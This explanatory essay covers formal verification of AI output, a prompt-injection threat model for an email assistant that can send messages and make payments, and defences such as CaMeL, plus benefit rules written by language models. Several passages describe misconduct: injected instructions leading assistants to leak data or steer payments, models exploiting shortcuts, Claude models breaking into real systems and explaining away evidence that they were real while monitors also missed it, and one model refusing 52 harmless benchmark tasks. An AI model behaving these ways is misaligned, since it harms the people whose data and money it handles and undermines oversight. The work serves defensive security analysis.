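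It is unclear how often models will try to cheat. De Moura warns in his slides that models trained by reinforcement learning "will exploit every shortcut". But Breitner, the developer who supervised the work on con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

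### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Even a perfect kernel guarantees only the formal statement as written, which may not be the one intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³). This mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove the statement.

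A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is worse. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately constructed an example from Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is zero. If the statement requires (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0 instead of *p* + *q* = *n*, the primes 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 upwards. For 20, Lean calculates 6 − 20 = 0. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because it proves the statement as written, and the error was in people reading that statement as Goldbach's conjecture.

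How much a person must read to rule this out varies widely. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses one of OpenAI's October results, about where a function that governs the spacing of primes can be zero. The other examples come from Xena.

| Result | What a person must read to know what the statement means |
|---|---|
| Limit on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | Nine lines, plus a definition from Lean's standard library |
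| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions, written by AI |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |

Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions in the classification.

Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, and Xena suspects that the company simply released unfinished work. Still, anyone who heard that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily believe that Lean had checked the conjecture.

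The written proof can also differ from the checked one. In September OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that one lemma in OpenAI's paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves less. Elsewhere the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. They argue that Lean has not checked the paper's own reasoning, though they don't dispute the theorem or claim that the paper is wrong.

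They also show how this can happen without anyone noticing. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect argument for a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong (at *x* = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it found the right factors and returned a valid proof. The proof establishes the claim but doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the original argument works.

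Bastounis and colleagues go further and prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. No automatic translator can therefore be perfect for all texts, but a mathematician can still read nine lines carefully.

### Checking a chatbot against company policy

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which applies a similar idea to chatbots. It became generally available in August 2025 and works roughly like this:

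1. A language model turns a company's policy document into logical rules, which staff can review and correct.
2. Each time the chatbot answers, language models translate the question and the answer into values that the rules can use.
3. A solver, which is a program for logic problems, works out whether the answer follows from the rules.

Suppose a policy lets employees with at least a year's service carry over up to five days of leave. An employee with two years' service asks whether she can carry over a week, and the chatbot answers yes. The solver approves this answer if the translating model records a week as five days, and rejects it if the model records seven. The solver works correctly in both cases, so the result depends entirely on the translating model, a learned component that runs before it.

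In mathematics, people can read the statement once and then let a model try any number of proofs. But every chatbot answer is a new statement, which a model translates into formal language just before the customer sees the reply. Staff can review the rules but not millions of translations. ChatGPT's silent correction of the bad factorisation suggests a particularly awkward failure, in which the translating model writes down what the chatbot should have said, so the solver approves a sentence that is wrong.

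Amazon advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), Bayless and colleagues at Amazon reported soundness above 99%, meaning that their system very rarely passed a wrong answer as valid. The system can translate an answer several times and check whether the translations agree. Both figures come from Amazon, the seller. Soundness does not measure how many correct answers the system fails to confirm, so a checker that rejected everything would have perfect soundness.

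The boiler's arithmetic applies here too. If a chatbot gives 10,000 wrong answers a year and the check passes 1% of them, 100 reach customers. But suppose that in 5% of cases the translating model misunderstands the sentence in the same way as the chatbot. Then the number is

10,000 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 595.

This is a real possibility when both are similar language models. A benchmark will reveal it only if the same kind of chatbot, not a person, wrote the wrong answers in the test.

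The check is still useful for policies made of clear conditions and numbers. It is much less useful for a rule such as "refund customers in exceptional circumstances", because a person or a model has to decide which circumstances are exceptional before the solver can do anything.

### Formal guarantees for AI safety

Some researchers want to require this kind of check for powerful AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues propose a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification, or will break it only with a very small probability.

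For an AI that doses insulin, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to each dose, and the specification might require that the chance of a dangerous low stay below one in a million per day. As with a shield, the proof would cover every situation in the model, even if the AI behaved well only during testing.

The effort of writing proofs used to be a strong objection to such plans, but it is now a much weaker one. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Compression suits this method because its central requirement, that unpacking a packed file must return the original, is easy to state. That requirement is incomplete, however, because a program could meet it without making any file smaller.

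The main reply is that the world is much harder to specify than a file. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people lack the models and measurements to get strong guarantees about complicated things such as human bodies. Even if the insulin proof had no errors, it might not protect a patient who goes running after a dose if the model left out exercise. The shields that protect physical machines have the same limit.

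Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specification is difficult, and they don't ask for a perfect world model. They argue that the model can include uncertainty and that a guarantee about one narrow danger is better than none. This is convincing for an insulin pump, because doctors can name the main dangers and measure blood sugar. It is much less convincing for a general assistant that advises millions of people, because nobody has written down which effects on those people would be acceptable, and writing proofs faster doesn't help with that. Mathematicians agree on exact definitions for finite simple groups, and stating their classification still took 5,600 lines. People don't agree on a definition of harm, and a formal one would probably be longer and harder to check.

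## An email assistant that calls fixed tools: building the threat model

Lean's kernel can reject a bad proof no matter who wrote it, because a person has already fixed the statement to prove. An email assistant's actions have no such statement to be checked against, and the assistant reads text from anyone who knows the user's address. Suppose the owner of a small building firm uses an assistant in which a language model reads her email and can call three tools. These are ordinary functions that programmers wrote and tested. One searches her files, one sends messages, and one makes payments from the firm's account.

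A threat model of this assistant describes what an attacker could want from it, how they could reach it and what would stop them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a similar assistant for email and calendars. It rules out the user as an attacker, because the assistant can only do what she can already do. The danger comes from other people whose text the assistant reads.

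### Assets, entry points and trust boundaries

The assets are whatever an attacker might want to steal, use or damage. They include the firm's money, the private information in the owner's mail and files, and her name, since colleagues trust messages from her account. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attacker who gets the assistant to ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. They also list deleting important emails as a goal. This assistant can't delete anything, but an attacker could still get it to leave a warning from the bank out of a summary.

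An entry point is any route by which an attacker's text reaches the model. Emails, attachments and calendar invitations are the obvious ones. The owner's private folders are another, because a search of them can return text from documents that suppliers sent her months ago.

A trust boundary is a place where information passes between parts that different people control. A stranger's text crosses one when it enters the model's input, and the model's output crosses another when it becomes a tool call. Ordinary software guards the second boundary by checking identity. The payment function checks that the request comes from the owner's logged-in session, and this check always passes because the assistant works inside her session.

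A payment function with no bugs can become unsafe when a model chooses the payee. Its designers assumed that whoever chose the payee was entitled to spend the money, but now anyone who can influence the model can influence where the money goes. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less.

The last step is to work out the worst outcome for each combination of tools, assuming that a stranger's email controls the model completely.

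| What the assistant can do | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| Read email | The owner gets a false or incomplete answer |
| Read email and search files | The same, but about more subjects |
| Read email and send messages | Private emails go to the stranger, or a colleague acts on a forged request |
| Read email, search files and send messages | Every file that the owner can open goes to the stranger |
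| Read email and make payments | The stranger receives as much money as the account allows |
| All of these | The stranger also learns from the files which payments look normal, and a message tells the bookkeeper to expect one |

The file search does little harm unless the assistant can also send something, so reviewing each tool separately would miss the most serious leak. The table is also based on the assumption that information can leave only through messages, which may be wrong. A payment's reference line carries text to the recipient, so an assistant that can't send messages could still leak a little information.

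### Why a model may obey a stranger's email

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it should process as one stream of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning about this in December 2025, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score a CV. If the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the model may treat that text as an instruction.

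SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that they may never have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training can make it favour some instructions over others, but it has no separate channel for data.

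He advises assuming that the worst case equals giving an attacker direct access to the tools, and limiting the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do without the model. He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't open the owner's files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule is sound, but it would also stop the assistant from answering a new customer's question with a price from the owner's files.

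In May 2026, six agencies from five countries, including the NCSC, published joint guidance on AI agents. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), lists privilege escalation (someone gaining more access than they should have) among the risks the guidance addresses.

### A filter that catches 99% of attacks

One common defence is a learned filter, a model trained to recognise injected instructions and block the messages that contain them. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks, and that each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. Over 1,000 attempts, about 10 will pass. The chance that at least one passes is

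1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996.

An attacker needs only 69 attempts for an even chance of success. Better filters help, but less than their percentages suggest.

| Share of attacks caught | Expected misses in 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

An attack succeeds only if it gets past the filter and the assistant's model then follows the injected instruction. If the model follows one in ten of the instructions that get through, the 99% filter and the model together stop 99.9% of attacks, and the second row applies.

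Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same failed message 1,000 times may achieve nothing, but the greater worry is an attacker who learns from each failure and can do much better than the table implies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks bypassed one combination of learned defences every time and 12 others with similar ease. But a burst of blocked messages is a useful alarm. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine their attacks.

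The newest models resist the standard attacks much better than older ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with no defence except their own training. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 faced only 949 attacks, so the true rate could be as high as 0.4% at 95% confidence. The researchers also warn that attackers who adapt to their target may succeed more often than the test attacks did, and cite a public competition in which every leading model failed at least sometimes.

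### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The other defence is a fixed policy that limits which data may reach which tool, whatever the model outputs. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It extends a design proposed in 2023 by Willison, a programmer who helped coin the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

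Suppose the owner writes, "Pay the latest bill from Hill Plumbing." CaMeL would turn this into a short program along these lines:

```
bill = find_email(sender="Hill Plumbing", newest=True)
details = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", bill)
pay(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

It handles the request in five steps:

1. A planning model reads the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails, and writes the program.
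2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from an email, a second model reads it. This "quarantined" model has no tools and can only return values in the requested format.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Here `details` comes from `bill`, which came from outside the firm.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a policy that people wrote. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the owner.

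An instruction hidden in the bill can't add a second payment or forward the owner's files, because the planning model never receives it. It could still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's 2023 design, which had the same two models, had no defence against this. CaMeL uses the policy to guard against it. The firm could allow payments to accounts the owner has already saved, and require her approval for any other account number that came from an email.

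The interpreter and the policy work like the gates in the earlier cases, but they check where the data came from instead of whether the output looks right. They don't have to recognise an attack, so the same rule applies however many times an attacker tries and however they word the attempt.

### The price in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. It also has 35 attacker goals, with the attacker's instructions appearing in the material that the tools return. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an early figure of 67% of tasks completed under CaMeL.

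The result depends heavily on the model. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 30.66% to zero, but also cut the share of tasks completed from 63.54% to 29.97%. During attacks, the assistant completed 48.27% of tasks without CaMeL and 33.39% with it. This gap was narrower because the attacks also disrupted the undefended assistant's work.

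Many tasks fail because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If the plumber's email says the bill is in an attachment and the program has no line for opening attachments, the assistant can't add one.

Some published results also leave out part of the loss in usefulness. CaMeL can run with the fixed program but without the policies, and it completes more tasks that way. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning the policies on halved CaMeL's usefulness on the banking tasks. Leaving them off would be a poor choice for the building firm, because the policy is what stops a payment to the wrong account.

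### Fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, think these comparisons are unfair to fixed policies. Assistants without such policies often ask the user to approve every action that matters, so their high scores depend on a lot of human work. People who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security expert, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

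Their alternative attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted too. The other lists who may read it. If the owner, the bookkeeper and the architect may read one document, and the owner, the bookkeeper and the bank may read another, then a summary of both gets the readers that the two lists share:

{owner, bookkeeper, architect} ∩ {owner, bookkeeper, bank} = {owner, bookkeeper}.

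The software checks the labels before a tool call. A payment needs a trusted decision and a trusted payee. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies such labels to an agent's command line, describes a more flexible rule for messages. A message can go out if every recipient may read its contents, or if no untrusted data influenced the decision to send it. The assistant can therefore send the summary to a new business partner who isn't on the list if the owner asks it to, but not if the request comes from a stranger's email.

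Kolluri and colleagues tested several assistants on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. One that needed approval for every consequential action finished only 24.3% of the tasks without human approval. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%. FIDES, an earlier Microsoft design that also hides untrusted text from the planning model, reached 50.1%. The team's new design, Prudentia, reached 59.1% because its planning model is given the policies and tries to avoid steps that would need approval. It requested about a third as many approvals as the first assistant.

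Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which marks it as trusted from then on. If an email from the user's accountant lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. The risk is that the user also endorses an instruction in the email that she didn't notice. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Garby and colleagues' assistant, which can also endorse data, and both involved plans that had endorsed untrusted text.

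Someone has to assign the labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, had to infer them from the tasks because AgentDojo has none. A firm would have to infer labels for years of old files, and one file labelled with too many permitted readers could leak without breaking any rule.

### Protected assistants that are unsafe together

In larger systems, one model often delegates tasks to several specialised ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested such a system, with CaMeL protecting each part. A coordinating assistant had to get a summary of job applicants from a database assistant and pass it to a messaging assistant to send to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database assistant treated it as data, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging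 assistant, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

Every part followed its own rules, but the data lost its "untrusted" label when it passed from one assistant to the next. Testing each assistant alone would not have shown this. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with a source of untrusted data has some request that lets the data change what the system does.

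Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two compartments. One holds instructions, and the software blocks anything that came from a tool from entering it. The other holds data, which the receiving assistant's planning model can't read. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any of the five models. When each assistant ran CaMeL separately, a few attacks had succeeded against GPT-4.1 (0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.4%).

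| Model | Tasks completed with no defence | With CaMeL in each assistant | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The figures for Claude Fable 5 cover only 45 of the 97 tasks. It refused the other 52, although they were harmless, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

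The strongest models lose much less than the others, probably because they are better at anticipating what a program will need. This weakens the main objection to CaMeL, that it makes assistants useless. But the models that lose least were seldom fooled by injected instructions in the first place. All these tests ran without policies, so a firm that turns policies on should expect a larger loss.

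### Attacks that follow the rules

A fixed program still uses the content of the emails. If the owner asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a colleague, any false calendar entry will appear in the message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a reply to an attacker could contain private information hidden from the user, so even a careful person might approve it. A policy on who may read the data can stop that leak, but no data-flow policy can verify that a schedule is true.

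False data can also determine which of the program's existing steps run. Suppose the owner says, "If the plumber reports that the job is finished, pay the rest." The program then has two branches, and a false report leads to a payment she authorised in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo, which gave an attacker many more choices to influence. A fake cookie notice could make the assistant click on an advertisement. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

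Some requests don't suit a fixed program. If the owner says, "Do what my accountant asks in her email," the steps are in the email. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that a general-purpose assistant must be able to change its plan, and accepts that this lets untrusted data influence the plan. As a compromise, FIDES lets the planning model read the hidden text but then requires approval for any consequential action.

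A policy also has to suit its tool. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that run commands on a computer, tested a simplified gate based on CaMeL and found that it barely changed how often attacks succeeded. The only added defence that measurably helped was a model trained to resist injection. The paper limits the gate result to its own version, which left out most of CaMeL. A plausible explanation is that a command line can do almost anything, so permission to use it does little to limit what happens. A rule such as "pay a saved supplier up to £500" is much easier to enforce.

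The interpreter can also make mistakes, and Garby and colleagues describe one in how CaMeL tracks secrets. For example, a program might start with a public note that reads "balance high" and change it to "balance low" if the account holds less than £10,000. CaMeL marks the note as secret only if the line that changes it runs. When the balance is high, the note stays public and reveals that the account holds at least £10,000. Researchers have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s. Garby and colleagues avoid it with a new programming language, and they proved in Lean that its labels track every such influence. The proof assumes that people label the sources correctly and put the right checks on the tools, so it has the same specification gap as any other formal proof.

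All these designs trust the user's request. Tallam and Miller object that users can paste in text somebody else wrote, and they propose screening requests before the planning model reads them. They also want a check on what the assistant shows the user, since a summary could repeat a stranger's instruction and the user might follow it. Both checks would probably rely on learned filters, which is a good reason to keep filters alongside fixed policies, even though a filter alone is too weak to protect a bank account.

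A threat model should also cover a model that does harm without any outsider's influence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests, and the company later found a fourth incident. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured network had left it open. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it said that the models had also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. It then tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These would have missed the most serious incident because they too accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated, so the same error would have defeated both the model and its monitor (a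 common cause). Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the network had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes them from a case in which UK government testers had deliberately given a model internet access.

The building firm can apply the same lesson by asking its bank to cap payments at £2,000 a day. If the assistant cannot change that limit, the firm can lose at most £2,000 a day through payments, even when the model, the labels and the policy all fail. No similar limit exists for the firm's files, because a single message can carry all the private information an attacker wants.

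## Benefit rules written by a language model

The email assistant's model makes new choices every time a message arrives, but a language model can also do all its work before a system goes into use. For example, a benefits agency might use a model to turn its policy manual into a program, which staff then install. The program gives the same answer for the same applicant every time, and nothing an applicant writes can reach the model. But if the model made a mistake in translating the manual, the program repeats it for everyone in the same situation.

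Governments began turning rules into programs before language models could help. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the practice, often called Rules as Code, to a New Zealand programme in 2018, and notes that most of this work is still at the pilot stage. Writing the programs by hand is expensive. *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* (Liss and Pradhan, 2026) reports that US states face large bills to update the computer systems that decide who gets Medicaid (health coverage for people on low incomes) and SNAP (help with buying food).

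### The Georgetown experiments

Researchers at Georgetown University tested whether language models could write rules and code for SNAP and Medicaid, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They began in June 2024 and published the results in March 2025 as Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*. In a separate test of how well chatbots answer benefits questions, they also used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

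In one experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without the policy manuals, it got every income and asset limit wrong but did well on citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states. When software searched the manuals and gave the model the relevant passages, the model got everything right except a few items, such as how long Georgia certifies a household for benefits. The researchers traced the Georgia error to their document collection, which lacked the passage on certification periods.

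In another experiment, researchers asked GPT-4o to write a working program that decides whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. They gave it the right excerpt from the manual and tried three ways of prompting it.

| Prompt | Did the code run? | Were its answers right? | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | Yes, but it was unstable | No | It used a fact about schooling that it never asked for |
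| Detailed instructions | Yes, more reliably | Partly | Limits written into the code, which makes updates harder |
| Separate steps: summary, outline, code | No | No | Conditions disappeared between steps |

In the version with separate steps, the summary included the rule that people aged 51 to 59 must register, but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six. The outline then exempted every caretaker, whoever they looked after. These mistakes are more dangerous than a crash with an error message, because the program can exempt the wrong people for years before anyone notices.

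The researchers judged the programs by hand, without test cases from policy experts. The experiment covered one task in one state, so it shows what kinds of error a model can make but not how often it makes them.

### Newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model. AI has since rewritten a widely used compression library and proved the new version correct, so undefined variables are unlikely to be the main problem today. Misread policies are harder to rule out, because code can run without errors and still apply the law incorrectly.

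In a later study of tax law, *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), models had to translate cases and some of the statutory rules into logic programs without seeing examples. The smaller models solved at most a handful of cases this way. OpenAI's o3 did better with this method than with any other in the study.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) compares models that decide each case themselves with a system in which a model writes the rules once and a solver applies them. It focuses on nested exceptions, where a requirement has an exemption that itself has exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers ran the other seven cases ten times each, and the model failed all 70 attempts. By April most of those failures had disappeared, although the model's name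 and version had not changed. An agency using the model directly to decide cases would have had no warning of this change, and the next one could make its decisions less accurate.

The solver matched the expected answer in all 225 of the study's scenarios. This result is less impressive because the expected answers came from formal rules, which the solver is designed to apply exactly. In a better test, using 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, the system beat three leading models, by up to 41 percentage points on some tasks. The researchers work for Aethis, which makes the system and is testing it on UK immigration cases, where solicitors still make the decisions.

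Models that answer benefits questions directly were still unreliable in mid-2026. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), the best model in June got 71.7% of SNAP questions right. Existing systems also make mistakes. The national payment error rate for SNAP, counting both overpayments and underpayments, was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. That rate covers errors of every kind, so better code would remove only some of them.

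### Did people "solely" define these rules?

The European Union's AI Act lists deciding who gets essential public benefits as a high-risk use. The duties for that use apply to such a program only if it is an AI system, and Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". No regulator or scholar seems to have published a view on whether this exclusion covers rules that a language model wrote. The Commission's 2025 guidelines don't mention the question.

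One argument for calling the program AI is that the exclusion covers only rules defined "solely" by people, and a model wrote these rules. The recital also describes AI systems as able to derive algorithms from "inputs or data", and a policy manual is an input. The European Commission says that the elements of the definition don't all have to be present during both development and use. It also limits "basic data processing" to software that involves no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". On this reading, the program can count as AI even though it runs without the model.

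The argument for classifying the program as ordinary software starts with Article 3(1), which requires an AI system itself to infer how to generate its outputs. Here the language model did the inferring, and it is a separate system that the agency no longer needs. A program that doesn't meet the main definition isn't AI, even if no exclusion covers it. People also defined the rules in a more important sense, because legislators and officials decided who qualifies and the model only translated their decisions into code.

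*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), the closest scholarly discussion, supports this second reading. It argues that a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, is not AI however complex it is, and neither is a system that decides asylum cases by applying rules people defined. But a compiler translates much more faithfully than GPT-4o did when it dropped the words "under six" from a rule about caretakers.

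On Poretschkin's analysis, a decision tree counts as AI even though the program that trained it is separate and a company could delete that program afterwards. The absence of the language model is therefore not enough to show that the benefit rules it wrote are ordinary software.

Rules written by a language model are better classified by where their content came from. A training program derives its cut-offs from past cases, without anyone deciding beforehand that they should matter. The age limit of six, by contrast, was in Georgia's manual before any model processed it. Code that only translates existing policy is therefore closer to ordinary software, but if the model generated the criteria, the code is closer to a learned decision tree.

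The distinction is hard to draw when the policy is vague. If a manual exempts people who provide "substantial care" and the model turns this into 20 hours a week, that threshold is new policy. An agency that wants to rely on the exclusion should choose the threshold itself and write it down before the model writes the rules.

Whether a system counts as AI could also depend on how it runs. The Georgetown scripts follow fixed steps, but Aethis's solver resembles the expert systems that the Commission counts as AI. A system with a solver might therefore be AI even if people wrote all its rules.

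### The consequences of each reading

If AI-written code makes a program an AI system, the benefits agency would have the Act's high-risk duties, which are reasonable for software that can deny someone food benefits. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and a definition that covered all of it would no longer separate AI from traditional software. The Act would still impose no duties for most of these programs. In lending or hiring, though, a program that does a simple calculation could become high-risk because a programmer accepted one line of code suggested by AI.

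The rule would also be hard to enforce because, as with the scorecards, an inspector couldn't tell from the finished code how it was made.

If the program is ordinary software, the agency avoids the Act's high-risk duties even if nobody competent checked the model's work. The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions would still apply. According to Bristows' *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe coding?*, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets minimum security standards from December 2027. Some software would also have to meet these standards, but it could do so and still apply the wrong age limit.

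This reading could also create a loophole. An agency could have a model study thousands of past decisions and write a few simple rules that reproduce them, then present the rules as ordinary code. Looking at where the rules came from would close the loophole, but only if the agency had to keep records of what it gave the model.

### Does human review change the answer?

If "solely" is read literally, human review makes little difference, because the model and the person who approves its rule have both helped to define it. The opposite argument is that officials often adopt rules that somebody else drafted, and people treat those rules as the officials' own. This argument is more convincing when the reviewer understood each rule and could have changed it.

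The credit scorecards suggest a stricter test. Small edits by an expert would not have changed the automated card's level, but replacing the computer's cuts would have. By analogy, a person could make the rules human-defined by rewriting them, but not just by signing them off. If a signature were enough, agencies would have a reason to collect signatures without paying for careful review. If the finished code is ordinary software no matter who defined the rules, review does not affect its legal status, though it still matters a great deal for accuracy.

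### What an auditor should examine

An audit should start with the finished rules, because they decide the cases and don't change until somebody edits them. An audit of a live model can go out of date overnight, as the spacecraft test showed.

Small programs allow very thorough testing. Suppose the work-registration program uses an age from 16 to 59 and six yes-or-no facts. There are then only

44 × 2⁶ = 2,816

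possible applicants, and a computer can list the program's answer for every one of them in a moment. The slow part is working out the correct answers. One solution is to have a second team write its own version from the manual and examine only the cases where the two programs disagree. If both teams use the same language model, however, it may misread the same sentence twice, and the programs will agree on the wrong answer (a common cause).

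A solver can also check whether the rules ever contradict each other or leave an applicant without an answer. Passing these checks doesn't show that the rules match the law, since a rule exempting every caretaker could pass even if the law exempts only some.

Ready-made test cases need checking too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes two records in a public test set with the same policy, question and applicant details. The correct response is listed as asking whether the applicant is Native American in one record, and as "No" in the other. The fact that explains the difference is in a field that isn't given to the system, so a deterministic program must fail at least one of them.

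Real disputes are another source of cases. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes turning SNAP law into formal rules and checking them against the explanations that agencies gave in California appeals. This check would miss people who never appealed. Outsiders also need access to the code, and when the Georgetown researchers published, no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source.

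The agency should keep the prompts, the source documents and a record of the exact model version, because they help to explain a mistake and find others like it. In the Georgia example, an auditor who saw which documents the model had received would know to check every rule that depended on the missing pages. These records are less useful as proof that the rules are right, since running the same prompt again may produce different code, and the company may have changed or withdrawn the model.

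An audit has different priorities for rules that a decision tree extracted from data. The auditor can't check a cut-off at age 23 against a statute, and so has to examine the past cases behind it, how well it predicts new ones and whom it disadvantages. For translated policy, the auditor mainly compares the rules with the legal text, and the language model's training data matters much less. The auditor should still measure how the results affect different groups, because a faithful translation of an unfair policy is also unfair.

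### How well do reviewers catch errors?

Human review of model-written rules should itself be audited, because reviewers can miss errors even when they are looking for them. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a test in which ChatGPT-4, in its January 2024 version, translated four legal statements into executable logic. The author judged the results and didn't notice three failures until preparing the paper. One person's check of four translations by an old model can't establish how often reviewers miss errors. Still, the author knew the method well and was studying its failures, and most agencies can't expect that of a busy official.

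Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that could make reviewers less careful, as it did with Uber's safety driver. Review also requires knowledge of both law and programming, because a benefits lawyer may not notice that a condition is missing from Python code, and a programmer may not know that the law contains it. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) suggests having the model produce code with separate, labelled parts for rules and exemptions, so that lawyers can inspect a visual version and compliance staff can run tests.

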